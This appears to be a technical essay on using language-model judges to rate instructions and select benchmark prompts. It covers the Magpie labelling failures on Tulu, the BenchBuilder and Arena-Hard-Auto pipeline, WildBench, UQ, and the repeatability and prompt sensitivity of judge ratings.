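The constraint can, however, replace an answer the software cannot read with a meaningless label. Suppose that without the constraint, the judge would write "cannot tell" with probability 0.9, "medium" with probability 0.06 and "hard" with probability 0.04. The software discards the 0.9 and rescales the rest, so the judge writes "medium" 60% of the time, and the output doesn't show that "cannot tell" was by far the most likely answer. Adding "cannot tell" to the permitted labels avoids this.

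### Failure rates on Tulu and SmolTalk

The two datasets in *Fixing It in Post* are Tulu, with 939,344 examples, and SmolTalk, with about 1.1 million. Each example contains at least one user request and a response. Djuhera and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the judge. They modified Magpie by adding the tolerant parser and putting an example of the output in each prompt. They also gave the judge whole conversations instead of the first exchange, and extended the context window to fit long ones.

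They report that the parser and the in-context examples together reduced post-processing errors by up to 15%, and that with all the changes the failure rate fell below 3%. The final datasets contain 911,782 Tulu examples and 1,024,791 SmolTalk examples, after losses of about 3% and 2% respectively.

It's hard to tell from these figures which change helped. The main text attributes the 15% reduction to the parser and examples together, while an appendix gives the same number at the end of its description of the parser. The size of the gain is also unclear without the original failure rate. A 15% relative reduction would take a failure rate of 3.5% to about 3%, which hardly matters, while a reduction of 15 percentage points could take it from 18% to 3%.

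A low failure rate doesn't show that the ratings are good, because a judge that wrote "medium" every time in perfect JSON would never fail. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a later study of preference data (pairs of better and worse responses), reuses the parser and the judge. It cites the earlier paper for the judge's "demonstrated reliability" on difficulty and quality. But the earlier paper chose Llama because Magpie already worked well with that family of models and because Llama spread its quality labels more evenly than Qwen2-72B-Instruct did. Neither reason is evidence of accuracy; random labels, for example, would be spread even more evenly.

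The lost examples may also differ from the rest. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the dataset, gives the original size of each source. Comparing these sizes with the counts after labelling shows very uneven losses:

| Source | Content | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath-TIR | Maths problems | 64,312 | 56,699 | 11.8% |
| Aya | Requests in many languages | 100,000 | 91,003 | 9.0% |
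| WildChat | Real users' conversations | 100,000 | 94,470 | 5.5% |
| Persona MATH | Model-written maths problems | 149,960 | 145,895 | 2.7% |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | Coding requests | 107,276 | 106,882 | 0.4% |
| FLAN v2 | Standard language tasks | 89,982 | 89,828 | 0.2% |
| All of Tulu | | 939,344 | 911,782 | 2.9% |

NuminaMath-TIR, Aya and WildChat make up 28% of the data but account for about 80% of the losses. Roughly 1,000 examples seem to have moved between headings from one set of counts to the other, but that is far too few to explain the pattern. Formulas, less common languages and long, untidy conversations may all make a judge more likely to break the format. WildChat is a log of real requests and lost examples at nearly twice the average rate, so its figure matters most to someone building a test from such a log.

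Losing 3% of the examples can remove a larger share of a small category. The judge labelled about 8% of the Tulu data "very hard". In the worst case, where every lost example was also very hard, more than a quarter of the very hard examples would be missing. Rating a few dozen of the failures by hand would show whether very hard examples are overrepresented among them.

### What in-context examples do to the ratings

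The task-labelling prompt of Djuhera and colleagues includes a filled-in example output with "Information seeking" as the main label, but no conversation that fits the label. The example shows the judge model the output format, but not when a request counts as information seeking. It may also bias the model towards that label. Rating the same sample again with a different label in the example would reveal any such bias.

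A full in-context example pairs an instruction with its correct rating, so it can also anchor the scale. This is most useful when the labels have no definitions. If the examples include a request for a packing list rated "easy" and a request for a tax plan covering two countries rated "hard", the judge can place "medium" between them.

Examples can also bias the ratings. *Calibrate Before Use*, a 2021 paper on GPT-3, found that the model favoured the most common label among its examples, as well as the label of the last example. If four of the five examples in a difficulty prompt are "hard", or if the last one always is, ratings may drift towards "hard" regardless of the instruction. Newer models may be less susceptible, but it is easy to balance the labels and shuffle the order.

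Choosing good examples is harder. If the "very easy" example is one line long and the "very hard" one is a page of code, the judge may treat length or code as a sign of difficulty. Length becomes a poor guide if the prompt pairs a short, very hard request, such as "Prove Fermat's Last Theorem", with a long, very easy one, such as fixing the typos in a pasted email.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested several prompting methods, including one that showed the judge models a perfect output scored 5 and a bad one scored 1. Most of the texts the judges rated were human-written reference answers, which should get high marks. With the basic prompt, one judge, Gemma 3 27B, gave them low averages: 2.29 for answers to questions, 3.15 for summaries and 2.90 for maths solutions. With examples, or with any of the other methods, its scores fell within the range of the other three judges. But examples barely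 changed how consistent scores were across languages. The coefficient of variation was 0.133 with them and 0.135 without.

Gemma's scores needed to rise, so the study can't show whether examples would help a judge that is too generous. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma et al., 2026) tested that case, although its judges rated images instead of instructions. Six models answered evaluative questions about 626 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Annotators from the United States and mainland China had answered the same questions, and the two groups often disagreed. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even for the 213 images that the U.S. annotators had rated 2 or lower.

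Lee and colleagues then placed five rated images before each question, one for every score from 1 to 5, which is about as balanced as a set of examples can be. They tried four versions, with ratings from U.S. or Chinese annotators and with American or Chinese imagery. On the Chinese images:

- The share of scores that were 1 or 2 didn't rise. It was 12.7% without examples and between 10.9% and 12.7% with them.
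- The share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.
- On images that the U.S. annotators had rated 2 or lower, the models gave a low score 16.5% of the time without examples and between 14.2% and 16.6% with them.

Even examples rated by U.S. annotators did not bring the models' ratings closer to those of the U.S. annotators. In all four versions, the average error against the U.S. ratings grew slightly, by 0.04 to 0.09 points, while the error against the Chinese ratings shrank by about the same amount. The results were almost the same regardless of which group had rated the examples.

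Together, the two studies suggest that examples may raise scores whether or not the scores were too low. This would look like a correction when the judge scores too low, as Gemma did, but would increase the error when the judge already scores too high. The second case is the likely one for instruction ratings if judges underuse "very poor" for users' requests as much as they underuse a score of 1 for images. A builder who adds examples should therefore test them on instructions that people have rated poor, as well as measuring overall agreement.

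The effect of a prompt also depends on the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues found that the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores and the prompting method for 1.2%. The interaction between the two, where a method affects some judges differently from others, accounted for 5.6%. On maths solutions, the interaction accounted for 29.7%, more than the judge alone. Translating the prompt into the language of the text, for instance, raised Gemma's scores by an average of 0.83 points and lowered those of another judge, Aya Expanse, by 0.32. A builder who switches models therefore needs to retest examples that worked well with the previous judge.

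### Weighting scores by probability

Even a well-anchored scale produces many ties, such as the hundreds of thousands of "medium" entries in the dataset by Zhao and colleagues. One solution is to use the probabilities behind the label. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *G-Eval*, a 2023 method for rating generated text such as summaries, multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

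score = Σ p(s) × s

Suppose that a judge rating an instruction gives probability 0.5 to a score of 3, 0.4 to a score of 4 and 0.1 to a score of 5. Its most likely answer is 3, but its weighted score is

0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.6

Suppose that for another instruction the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a score of 3, 0.4 to a score of 2 and 0.1 to a score of 1. The most likely score is again 3, but the weighted score is 2.4. Weighting therefore clearly separates two instructions that would otherwise get the same rating.

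Some providers do not reveal these probabilities. *G-Eval* had this problem with GPT-4, so it asked for each score 20 times and used the frequencies. For the first instruction above, 20 answers might include ten 3s, eight 4s and two 5s, which again gives 3.6. This costs 20 times as much and is less exact. In this example, the average has a standard error of about 0.15, so a difference of 0.1 between two instructions could easily be due to chance.

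Mehrabi and colleagues used a variant that needs less compute. They had the judge answer three times and kept the most common score, averaging only when all three differed. This makes the scores steadier but discards most of the extra detail, because answers of 3, 3 and 5 produce the same result as 3, 3 and 3.

Magpie's labels "very easy" and "very hard" both begin with "very", so a program that uses only the next token's probabilities can't distinguish the two ends of the scale. It has to compute the probability of each complete label, or the builder can use the digits 1 to 5 instead. A weighted score also treats the steps between labels as equal, as Magpie's averages do, and it hides how the probability is spread. The score is 4 whether a judge puts all its probability on 4 or splits it evenly between 3 and 5.

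Weighted scores also work less well when the judge writes an analysis first. Once it has written that the slow database needs only an index, it may give "easy" a probability of 0.98. On another run, it may write that the database needs a redesign and give "very hard" a probability of 0.97. Each run looks almost certain because the uncertainty is about the cause of the problem, and the judge has already picked a cause in the knowledge field before it gives a rating. To capture that uncertainty, the builder has to rerun both the analysis and the rating several times and average the scores.

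## Turning the ratings into an evaluation set

To turn a log of rated instructions into an evaluation set, the builder has to decide what score is high enough, how many instructions to take from each topic, and whether a person should read them before they go in. Li and colleagues published both their selection rules for BenchBuilder and several tests of the resulting set, so their pipeline shows how these decisions affect the result.

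### From 200,000 requests to 500

BenchBuilder works in five steps:

1. It starts with 200,000 Chatbot Arena requests and removes duplicates. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues also dropped conversations of more than one turn and requests in languages other than English, which left 75,000.
2. An embedding model turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests about similar things get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the requests into about 4,000 topics.
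3. GPT-4-Turbo scores each request from 0 to 7 by counting how many of the seven criteria it meets.
4. The pipeline removes requests that score under 6 and topics that average under 5.
5. It draws two requests from each of 250 remaining topics.

The result is a set of 500 requests called Arena-Hard-Auto.

Sampling by topic keeps popular subjects from filling the set, because a rare topic contributes as many requests as a common one. Using the topic average also reduces the effect of errors in single scores. The 75,000 requests fall into 4,000 topics, or about 19 per topic, and an average of 19 scores is much steadier than one score. If the judge mistakenly gave one greeting a 6, the greeting would still be removed along with its topic, which averaged 2.7.

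There are two published cut-offs for topics. The team's blog post on Arena's website and the first version of the paper both describe keeping topics that average at least 6 out of 7, rather than 5. When GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled the 75,000 requests, only 0.2% scored 7, so on those labels a topic could average 6 only if nearly every request in it scored exactly 6. A topic of physics problems averaged 5.0 and one on image processing averaged 5.5, so both would pass the lower cut-off and fail the higher one. But if the pipeline removes requests under 6 before it computes the averages, every remaining topic passes both cut-offs.

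Some of the selected requests are less demanding than their scores imply. One request in the Hugging Face copy of the set (Hugging Face is a site for sharing models and data) is a single line asking for the code for a to-do list app built with a common set of web tools. A to-do list is a standard tutorial exercise, and the user describes no features, so it's hard to see how the request meets six criteria. Its topic label is "Plate Stacks and Katamari", which suggests that the clustering algorithm grouped it by the word "stack". If so, the topic's average score was not a useful check on the score of this request.

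Labelling is cheap. Using GPT-4-Turbo to label all 200,000 requests costs an estimated $500, which is a quarter of a cent per label and $1 for each of the 500 requests selected. With Llama-3-70B, the total is $45, or 9 cents per selected request. Grading one model's answers to the finished set costs about $20 according to the published paper and $25 according to the first version, so after 20 to 25 models, grading has cost more than labelling with GPT-4-Turbo.

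The first version also used a cheaper judge as a preliminary filter. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored every request, and GPT-4-Turbo then scored only those that had received at least 5 and belonged to topics averaging at least 3. About a third of requests received 5 or more, so the expensive model scored at most about a third of them. However, the filter also discarded any good request that GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored too low.

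### How many selected requests really qualify

A judge that is usually right can still fill a set with requests that don't belong there. Suppose that 18% of requests truly deserve a score of 6 or more, and that the judge is right 86% of the time, both for requests that qualify and for those that don't. Out of 1,000 requests, we would expect:

| | Judge keeps | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
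| Qualifies | 155 | 25 | 180 |
| Doesn't qualify | 115 | 705 | 820 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The judge keeps 270 requests, and only 155 of them qualify:

(0.18 × 0.86) / (0.18 × 0.86 + 0.82 × 0.14) ≈ 0.57

About 57% of the selected requests qualify, even though the judge is right 86% of the time. Requests that don't qualify are so common that, even with a small error rate on them, the judge selects almost as many of them as requests that do qualify.

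Both figures are close to those Li and colleagues report, but they are only illustrative. The 18% resembles the 17.9% of requests that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored at 6 or more, but that is the share the judge kept, which can differ from the share that qualifies. If a judge with these error rates kept 17.9% of requests, only about 5% of all requests would qualify, and about a quarter of those it kept.

The 86% resembles GPT-4-Turbo's 85.6% agreement with the majority vote of three other models. That agreement overstates GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy if all four models misunderstand "problem-solving" in the same way. If 85.6% is the accuracy for a single criterion and errors are independent, all seven labels are right for only about a third of requests (0.856⁷ ≈ 0.34). The total can still be right when two errors cancel out, but with a cut-off at 6 out of 7, one or two errors can change whether a request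 is selected.

A classifier described in Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* shows the same problem. Llama-3.1-70B sorted requests into creative writing and everything else, with 96.1% accuracy measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels. It found 96.6% of the requests GPT-4o-mini had labeled creative, but only 66.7% of the requests it selected had that label. These figures imply that about 7.5% of the sample was creative writing. Because the category is so rare, wrongly selecting just 4% of the other requests is enough to make one-third of the selection wrong.

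A builder can improve the selection by making good requests more common before applying the cut-off. If removing weak topics raised the share of qualifying requests from 18% to 60%, 90% of the requests selected by the same judge would qualify. This may be the most valuable effect of BenchBuilder's topic filter, although it occurs only if good requests cluster by topic.

### Testing whether selection helps

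To compare test sets, Li and colleagues define two measures, which they compute for pairs of models.

**Separability** is the share of model pairs that a test can tell apart with confidence. It is calculated by resampling the results many times to get a 95% confidence interval for each model's score, then counting the pairs whose intervals don't overlap. A test can have high separability and still rank the models in the wrong order, for example if it consistently scores them on something unrelated to quality.

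**Confidence agreement** compares the test's ranking of models with a reference ranking, here the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. A pair of models counts as 1 if both rankings separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if the rankings put them in opposite orders, and 0 if the test can't separate them. The score is the average over all pairs.

The first version of the paper averages confidence agreement over all pairs, while the blog post counts only pairs that the human votes can separate. The published numbers seem to follow the blog post. Human votes separated only 85.8% of pairs, so an average over all pairs could not have exceeded that figure, but Arena-Hard-Auto's published agreement was 89.1%.

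On 20 leading models of April 2024, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs and MT-Bench separated 22.6%. MT-Bench's confidence agreement was only 26.1% because it could separate so few pairs. The 20 models make 190 pairs, and both of MT-Bench's percentages correspond to about 43 of them, so MT-Bench put nearly every pair it could separate in the same order as human voters did.

Much of that weakness comes from MT-Bench's small size. The comparison used 160 prompts per model for MT-Bench and 1,000 for Arena-Hard-Auto, which presents each of its 500 requests twice with the answers in swapped positions. Confidence intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so having 6.25 times as many would make the intervals about 2.5 times tighter even if the questions were no better. Li and colleagues report intervals three times tighter. The estimate is rough because the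 two tests also grade answers differently, but it suggests that the ratings explain little of the improvement.

Li and colleagues compared the selected set with two random samples of 500 requests from the Arena data. This comparison is more informative because the sets are the same size. Confidence agreement was 84.2% for the selected set, against 57.5% and 66.1% for the random samples. The random samples differ by 8.6 points, so chance in sampling affects the score, but the selected set is still 18.1 points above the better one.

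This result is stronger than it looks because the human ranking comes from votes on all kinds of English requests, which a random sample resembles more closely than a set of hard requests does. The random samples still agreed less with the ranking, presumably because many ordinary requests are too easy to reveal a difference between two good models. However, the test compares the whole pipeline with no pipeline, so it can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of spreading requests across topics. Adding a comparison set with two requests per topic, drawn regardless of score, would separate the two effects.

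Li and colleagues also applied BenchBuilder to WildChat, a log of real conversations that later supplied part of Tulu, and tried Llama-3-70B as the judge instead of GPT-4-Turbo. In both cases, the selected requests again did better than randomly chosen ones, so the method doesn't depend on one website or one company's model.

Li and colleagues also tested the scores directly by taking 50 requests at each score from 0 to 7 and having GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and the weaker Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 won more often as the score rose, and the gap widened similarly between Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku and between Mistral Large and Mixtral. They grouped the scores in pairs, so each point rests on about 100 requests and has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show a broad trend, but not to show that a request scoring 6, just above the cut-off, is more useful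 than one scoring 5, just below it.

### When the judge also grades the answers

In the main version of Arena-Hard-Auto, GPT-4-Turbo both chose the requests and graded the answers. This could make the test look better than it is, because GPT-4-Turbo might select requests whose answers it can easily compare, or requests that models like itself handle well. This concern applies more to the widening gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, where no person judged the answers, than to the comparison with random samples, where the reference is a ranking by human voters.

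The team acknowledges in its post on Arena's website that both the selection and the grading could be biased. When Claude 3 Opus graded the answers instead, the scores of Claude models generally rose, although it still rated one GPT-4 model above itself. GPT-4-Turbo did better as a grader on separability and agreement. The two graders' verdicts matched or differed by only one step 80% of the time.

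Hard requests are also harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) tested judges of responses and found that their accuracy fell as the questions became more difficult. On questions from GPQA, no judge exceeded 70%, when guessing would have given 50%. Those judges are now old, but the problem returns whenever a builder selects requests near the limit of what the grader can do. A harder set can increase both the real differences between models and the number of grading errors.

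Newer versions have changed the graders and the mix of requests. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, Arena-Hard v2.0 has 500 new hard requests and 250 creative writing requests, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as graders. The creative writing requests partly offset the original's tilt towards technical subjects.

In the Arena's hard-prompts category, people grade the answers, which avoids the problem of a shared judge. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 20% of requests that Llama-3-70B scored 6 or more, and ranked models using only the votes on those requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had been about level with an early GPT-4 on English requests, dropped well below it. Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama-3-70B, whose scores had selected the requests. Any bias in the selection towards Llama models was too small to prevent either change.

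LMArena's expert label, which replaces the seven criteria with one judgment about expertise, gives a clearer measure of how much selecting requests spreads out the models' scores. LMArena compared the range of scores among the top 30 models in three categories, using the same number of human votes for each so that a smaller sample wouldn't widen the range by chance. The range was 56 points for all requests, 66 for hard ones and 84 for expert ones.

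Each vote on an expert request therefore gives a builder more information. A range 1.5 times as wide improves precision as much as collecting about 2.25 times as many votes, since precision grows with the square root of the number of votes. But the expert label keeps only 5.5% of requests, discarding about 17 votes for each one it keeps. Selecting expert requests saves money for a builder who pays for every graded answer, but a website that already has the votes loses precision by ignoring most of them.

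It may still want to do so, because expert requests can produce a different ranking. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* (December 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465 on general requests, while on expert requests Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440. On the usual Elo scale, a 105-point gap means the stronger model wins about 65% of the time. More votes on general requests would have made it more certain that the two were nearly equal there, but would not have shown that experts prefer Claude.

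### Several judges and a human check

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings to remove easy requests rather than to find the best ones. The team started with a million WildChat conversations and removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, and toxic or non-English conversations. They also discarded near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device, so that no single user could supply dozens of similar tasks.

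GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then analysed the knowledge and reasoning each task required and rated its difficulty on five levels. Lin and colleagues removed a task only if all three models rated it "easy" or "very easy". From the rest, they sampled 1,500 tasks in roughly the same mix of categories as the original log. Human reviewers then used short summaries by GPT-4-Turbo to help them remove nonsensical tasks, which left 1,024.

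The rule for removing tasks is lenient because a single judge can keep an easy task in the pool. If each judge wrongly rated an easy task as medium or harder 14% of the time, and their errors were independent, 36% of easy tasks would stay in the pool (1 − 0.86³). Requiring all three judges to rate a task medium or harder would keep only 0.3% of easy tasks (0.14³), but would also reject more hard ones. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real difference between the two rules is probably smaller.

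WildBench's human check removed nearly a third of the sampled tasks. WildBench had no separate rating for clarity, and a difficulty rating can't be relied on to catch nonsense because a muddled request may well look hard. BenchBuilder includes clarity among its criteria and has no human check. Omitting the check makes the set cheaper to update but leaves in requests like the to-do list app.

Lin and colleagues also kept the natural mix of topics in WildBench. By contrast, they found that over 57% of Arena-Hard's requests were about coding. WildBench's scores for individual answers correlated at 0.95 with human votes on the Arena's hard tasks, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard. The two tests differ in requests, graders and scoring methods, so the small advantage doesn't show that WildBench's filter is better.

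### Pipelines since 2025

Later pipelines have made the judge's task more specific and, in some cases, shown the judge more than the instruction. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for hard questions among about 3 million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Simple rules cut these to 33,916. Among other requirements, a question had to be at least two years old and have enough views and votes to show that people had seen it and cared about it.

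GPT-4o then tried to answer each one, and a reasoning model such as o4-mini rated the question with that answer in view. It estimated two probabilities, that the answer was correct and that an expert could solve the question. It also decided whether the question was well defined, solvable in principle and objective. Nie and colleagues ran each rating three times and kept questions that met all of these conditions:

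- The average estimated chance that the answer was correct was at most 40%.
- The average estimated chance that an expert could solve the question was at most 70%.
- All three runs gave a "yes" on each of the three yes/no criteria.

This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers and the sites' own votes produced a final set of 500.

Having the judge look at an attempted answer brings the rating closer to measured difficulty, but the judge is then partly rating the response. If it can't tell that a wrong answer is wrong, it will discard a hard question as easy. The unanimity rule is also strict, because a question needs nine "yes" verdicts. If a sound question got a "yes" 90% of the time and the runs were independent, it would pass only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Nie and colleagues had millions of questions to choose from, so they could lose good ones and still have enough, but a builder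 with a log of 2,000 instructions might not.

The paper reports that the filter cut the average estimated chance of a correct answer from 51.2% to 14.1%, and takes this as a sign that the questions became harder. But the filter removed questions using those same estimates, so the average was bound to fall even if the estimates were poor. Better evidence of difficulty is that people had left these questions unanswered for years, and that the best model tested passed the paper's automatic checks on only 15% of the final set.

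A filter can also remove unusable requests without selecting for hard ones. In 2026, Arena used a language model to filter requests to its image generators. It removed about 15%, including requests for a video, for a résumé in text form, and for edits to an image that the user hadn't uploaded. When Arena recomputed the ranking from the remaining human votes, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them. This fits the idea that votes on meaningless requests are close to random, which pulls all models towards the same score. Because this kind of filter keeps most of the data, the ranking loses far less precision than it would with a filter that keeps only the hardest 5%.

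A builder who selects for difficulty can end up selecting ambiguous requests by accident. In *CS-54k* (2025), a set of questions about AI research, the judge scores five aspects of difficulty from 1 to 5, including ambiguity. BenchBuilder scores a request higher for being unambiguous, but adding up these five scores would raise the score of a request with several valid interpretations. The *CS-54k* prompt keeps the scores separate and has the judge flag ambiguous questions, so a builder can select on the other four aspects and send the flagged questions to a person.

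Another change is to select whole conversations. BenchBuilder discards conversations longer than one turn, although users often explain what they want only after seeing a first attempt. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) criticises Arena-Hard-Auto for this and builds coding tests from longer exchanges, with the user's corrections and added requirements as grading criteria. An opening request that looks incomplete may then be usable, because later turns supply the missing details.

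*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) also has judges rate the finished set. The paper covers tests for customer-service agents and similar systems, where each task has a description, an expected behaviour and a starting database, and all tasks share a policy document. Four measures assess the set's consistency, complexity and coverage of the policy. A hundred clear and difficult tasks about refunds would make a poor test if the policy also covered lost luggage, but ratings of individual tasks would not reveal the gap. A set built from a general log of requests has no policy document to compare it with, so its builder has to decide what it should cover. The topics BenchBuilder finds in the log can help, but they cover only what users happened to ask about.

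## Whether the same instruction gets the same rating twice

BenchBuilder keeps a request that scores 6 and drops one that scores 5, so if a judge gives the same request a 5 on some runs and a 6 on others, whether it enters the set depends on chance. Ratings can vary even when the builder changes nothing, because of the judge's random choice of words and rounding in the computer's arithmetic. They can also change with the wording of the rating prompt, the scale, the version of the model, and the choice of judge.

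Poor repeatability also limits how well a rating can predict anything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains the rule from psychological testing that a measure's correlation with any other variable can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. Difficulty ratings with a reliability of 0.40 could therefore correlate with true difficulty at no more than √0.40 ≈ 0.63.

### Asking the same judge again

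In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judge models three times each with the same prompts and settings. The models rated responses, not instructions. In one test they judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, and in another they picked the better of two chatbot conversations from MT-Bench. The table gives each model's agreement with itself, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

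| Judge | Summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. Repeatability also depended on the criterion. When scoring summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were quite consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency. Anyone building an instruction rater should therefore test the repeatability of its clarity, completeness and difficulty ratings separately.

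A newer judge with narrower questions was much more consistent. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to check answers to 110 questions about the EU's AI Act against short lists of pass/fail criteria. Across three runs at temperature 0.1, the overall scores varied by less than 1%. The model, temperature and type of question all differ from Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, so we can't tell which made the judge more consistent.

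Overall scores can also hide changes in individual ratings, because the changes partly cancel out. A builder selects instructions one at a time, so the individual changes matter more. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 computer-made transcriptions of tables three times. All three scores matched in 68.6% of cases, but the largest gap was 25 points. Each table had eight transcriptions, and the three runs agreed on which scored highest for only 41% of the tables.

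A judge's apparent repeatability depends on the statistic used. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* reports results from several models that each scored clinical summaries in five runs. The intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items, was at least 0.88 for every model. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. A one-point difference between runs counts as complete disagreement under kappa, but it barely lowers the ICC if the items differ widely. Kappa is therefore more relevant when selecting instructions with a cut-off score.

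Exam questions are closer to instructions than answers are, because questions and instructions both set a task. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six judges which of two questions was harder, then showed them the same pair in reverse order. The questions came from two US licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. Across 24,200 pairs, the judges picked the same question both times in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the judge and exam, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the inconsistency may come from a preference for whichever question is shown first, or second, so repeating a pair in the same order would probably give more consistent results.

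### What still varies at temperature zero

At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely token, so it should give the same output every time. In practice it may not, because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

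A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes work by He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that this is often the main cause of the variation. The computation is repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins.

The differences are small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured them while models solved maths and coding problems on two or four processors. With BF16, a common number format, the probability of the most likely token had a standard deviation of about 0.002 to 0.005. With FP16, which keeps more digits, it was below 0.001. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between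 0.2 and 0.8. Neither experiment involved ratings, but ratings are produced by the same arithmetic. A judge that gives "hard" a probability of 0.98 will almost always repeat that rating, but it may switch if "hard" has a probability of 0.501 and "medium" 0.499.

Writing an analysis before the label gives the output more chances to change. If one token in 1,000 is close enough to a tie to change, a one-token label changes 0.1% of the time, but a 50-token analysis has at least one changed token about 5% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A changed word can then lead the judge to a different explanation of why the database is slow.

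*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software is starting to adopt methods that give the same result regardless of the batch. These methods make ratings repeatable but not more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off sampling, accuracy on the summaries was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average of single runs, which is within the normal variation between runs.

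### Rewording the rating prompt

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests small changes to the rating prompt. Seven judges, run at temperature 0, rated summaries, chatbot replies and images, but not instructions. Each judge used the original prompt and three edited versions: one with typos in five important words, one with three extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives.

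Item response theory comes from exams, where a student's ability and a question's difficulty together determine the chance of a right answer. Here the rated text takes the place of the student, and each wording of the prompt takes the place of a question. The graded response model, a version for ordered scores, gives the probability that text j scores at least k under wording p:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

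θ_j is the text's underlying quality, as estimated from the judge's scores, and is the same for all four wordings. β_pk is the quality at which a text has an even chance of scoring at least k. α_p is how sharply the wording separates better texts from worse ones.

Suppose α is 2 and the threshold β for a score of 4 is 0.5. A text with θ = 0.5 has a 50% chance of scoring 4 or more, and a text with θ = 1.5 has an 88% chance. If swapping a word in the rating prompt for a synonym raises the threshold to 1.0, the first text's chance falls to 27%, although the text hasn't changed.

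The paper derives two measures of consistency from this model. Prompt consistency, C_V, measures whether each score covers a similar range of quality under every wording. For each wording, the researchers group the texts by score and average the variances of θ within the groups. C_V is the standard deviation of the four averages divided by their mean. If the averages are 0.19, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.21, the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so C_V is 0.05. Lower is better, and the paper treats values up to 0.10 as acceptable.

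Like Spearman correlation, C_V doesn't detect a constant shift. If a new wording lowers every score by one point, the same texts still fall into the same groups, so C_V doesn't change.

Marginal reliability, ρ, compares the differences between texts with the uncertainty about each one:

ρ = Var(θ̂) / (Var(θ̂) + average σ²)

Here θ̂ is a text's estimated quality and σ² is the uncertainty of that estimate. The paper's minimum reliability of 0.7 applies to ρ. ρ uses only the judge's own scores, so it doesn't test validity.

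A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When rating the complexity of chatbot replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a good ρ of 0.87 but a C_V of 1.08, over ten times the acceptable level. On a yes/no question about whether replies were understandable, no judge's ρ exceeded 0.53. No judge met both standards on every criterion.

The researchers then varied the prompt for rating replies in conversations, which originally used a 3-point scale. The table shows averages for six of the seven judges across naturalness, coherence and engagingness.

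| Rating prompt | C_V (lower is better) | ρ (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 points | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Detailed instructions | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Detailed instructions and reasoning first | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Original with 5 points | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Original with 7 points | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning and 5 points | 0.19 | 0.91 |

Detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to wording but left marginal reliability almost unchanged. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale reduced the share of measurement error from about 20% to 7%, and a seven-point scale brought no further gain. Part of the improvement comes simply from five levels carrying more information than three. The seventh judge, GPT-4o-mini, became less consistent when it reasoned first, with its C_V for naturalness rising from 0.21 with detailed instructions alone to 0.47 with reasoning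 added.

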